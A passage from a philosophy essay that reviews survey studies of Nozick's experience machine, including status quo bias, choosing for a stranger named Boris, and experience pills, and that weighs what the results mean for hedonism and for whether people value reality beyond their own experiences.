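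Citing only the 13 per cent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, makes the students sound much fonder of the machine than they were. The groups were so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The Monaco result is also awkward for hedonists, because if the students had wanted only pleasant experiences, far more of them should have left for Monaco than for a life they knew nothing about.

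### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's version doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove it. He first gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them chose reality. He gave another 77 a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must choose permanently between the machine and reality, and will forget having chosen. Asked what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", 54.5 per cent of these students chose the machine.

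Acceptance therefore rose by about 40 percentage points. Weijers also tested versions in between, and reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) how much each change contributed. Rewriting the story to remove distractions, while people still chose for themselves, added 16 points. Making the choice about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Even if we count the last two changes as removing status quo bias, a good deal of the original reluctance had some other cause.

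Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could care about reality and still think the extra happiness mattered more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people said he should choose the real life.

Critics call this the freebie problem. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that people's judgements are distorted when they can have a good without giving anything up. Even a hedonist who was 99 per cent sure of her theory might choose reality in case she was wrong. Rowland also did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 said they would have preferred that option.

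The freebie problem is serious for measuring how much reality matters to people, but less so for testing the triggering argument, which says that nobody wants anything in the outside world except as a means. Even a slight concern for reality would refute this, and a choice in which people give up nothing to get reality is a sensible way to detect one. The bigger limitation is that Rowland asked what was best for Boris, which may differ from what people want for themselves.

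### Friends, family and pills

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students might not have been biased, because leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone they knew, and it isn't irrational to want to keep your friends.

Weijers's 2018 survey gives this some support. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine where they would enjoy the company of enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of these, 42 per cent said they should accept. A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

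The machine offers the same company in both versions. Anyone who wanted only the experience of friendship should have accepted the first offer, since the story promised that life inside would be vastly more enjoyable. So the extra 26 per cent in the second group seem to be people who would have stayed out for their real friends. We can't be sure, because some people may not have believed the promise until life outside became lonely. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers concludes that reality doesn't matter as much as people do. Even if he is right, real friends are part of the world outside one's head.

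In a 2018 study comparing the experience machine with pills, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill" that improves how life feels while the user stays in the world. The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) mentions a third option, a pill that improves people's abilities without changing how they perceive reality.

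The figure may be higher for the experience pill because people want contact with the world, which the pill doesn't take away, or because pills are familiar and people find tanks creepy. Either way, someone who takes the pill may want more than good feelings. As with Byrnes's weak drive, she may want to feel better and also want her friend to be well.

In 2021, K. Inglis described something closer to wireheading. Her machine provides constant pleasure, rather like heroin, with no simulated world, and every sentient being is plugged into one. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent said yes. But the question was about everyone's future, so a participant could say no and still be tempted to plug in herself.

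### A weaker concern, or a bias

On one reading of these surveys, people care about the outside world but will give up contact with it if they gain enough by doing so. Rowland points out that this explains why far more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to plug in. This fits the same reading, but he tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and he described this as fishing.

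On the other reading, people refuse because of a bias that has nothing to do with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours this kind of explanation. If it is right, these refusals don't refute the triggering argument. In Weijers's account of status quo bias, people count a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose a woman wants only reward signals, her present life gives her 10 units, and the machine would give her 15. If she counts the loss of her present life double, she weighs a gain of 15 against a loss of 20 and refuses. If she instead learned that she was already in a machine and that reality would give her 15 units, she would refuse to leave for the same reason.

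So a preference for the status quo could produce both main results in someone who cared about nothing outside her own head. But the arithmetic works only if the machine is less than twice as good as ordinary life. Nozick's machine can provide *any* experience, so anyone who believed the story would expect more than 15 units from it.

Philosophers are not much better than other people at ignoring such distractions. Löhr found in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that they too gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the scenario. Changes in wording also shift the results a lot, and the choice in these surveys was only hypothetical.

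The first reading still seems more likely. Status quo bias can't easily explain why over 90 per cent of people chose reality for Boris when his past was evenly divided and his happiness was the same either way. But the surveys support only the modest conclusion that many people give some weight to what is real, and that a large minority would give it up for a better experience. Even that counts against the triggering argument, which implies that people give reality weight only as a means.

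### The horror of plugging in

A hedonist can try to explain even sincere refusals by what people feel when they choose. On this account, they refuse because the thought of floating in a tank is horrible, just as some people with toothache avoid the dentist although they know they would feel better afterwards. Nozick told his readers to disregard this distress, but they may not be able to. Sober and Wilson thought a reply like this was enough to defend hedonism against the experience machine.

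Some people probably do refuse because of such feelings. When Weijers made the choice about a stranger, Boris, acceptance rose by 12 points, perhaps because people no longer had to imagine getting into the tank themselves. But 45 per cent of those who read about Boris still chose reality for him, even though they had no reason to dread being plugged in themselves. The distress is also not always a fear of something unfamiliar. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew her stimulator well, and she begged others to limit her access to it.

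The reason the thought is horrible also matters. A woman who dreads the machine because it would take her away from her children is distressed because she cares about them. If she minded only the distress, she could solve her problem by taking a tranquilliser before entering the machine.

### When the chooser will never find out

Many people buy life insurance or write a will so that their children will have money after they die. They will never see the result, but a hedonist can say that they want only the peace of mind it gives them now. To test that claim, we have to separate the peace of mind from the money.

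In a thought experiment, a father with thirty days to live must sign one of two papers. The first leaves his savings to his children, but he will spend his last month believing they will get nothing. The second leaves them nothing, but he will believe they are well provided for. He understands this when he signs, and then a drug makes him forget it.

Suppose each day of peace is worth 1 to him and each day of worry is worth −1. If he cares only about his feelings, the first paper is worth −30 and the second is worth 30 minus the distress he feels while signing it. He will choose the first only if that distress exceeds 60, so a minute of distress would have to outweigh the difference between a peaceful month and a worried one.

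That is possible, but suppose he can take a sedative before he signs. If he wants only to avoid distress, he should welcome it, because it would let him sign the second paper calmly. My guess is weak evidence, but I doubt many loving parents would ask for the sedative. A hedonist could reply that the thought of taking it would also be too distressing, but that would make the theory no easier to test than the micro-pleasure that Soares's philosophers invented.

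If some parents would sign the first paper, a brain that learns from reward signals can evidently produce a desire that it will never know was fulfilled. A possible explanation, based on Byrnes's account, is that the father learned to value his children's welfare while he could see them, and his world model lets him apply that value to years when he won't be there.

Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection should favour parents who want their child to do well as well as wanting to feel good themselves. A parent who looks after a child only to feel good will neglect it whenever those feelings don't match the child's needs. Wanting the child to do well provides a second motive that can take over when this happens. The argument gives some support for desires that go beyond one's own states, but evolution may instead have made the feelings reliable enough to ensure good care on their own.

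Whether the money does the father any good is a separate question. Some philosophers think that only experiences can be good or bad for a person. They would say the money does him no good, because he will be dead when his children receive it, but they can still accept that he wanted them to have it.
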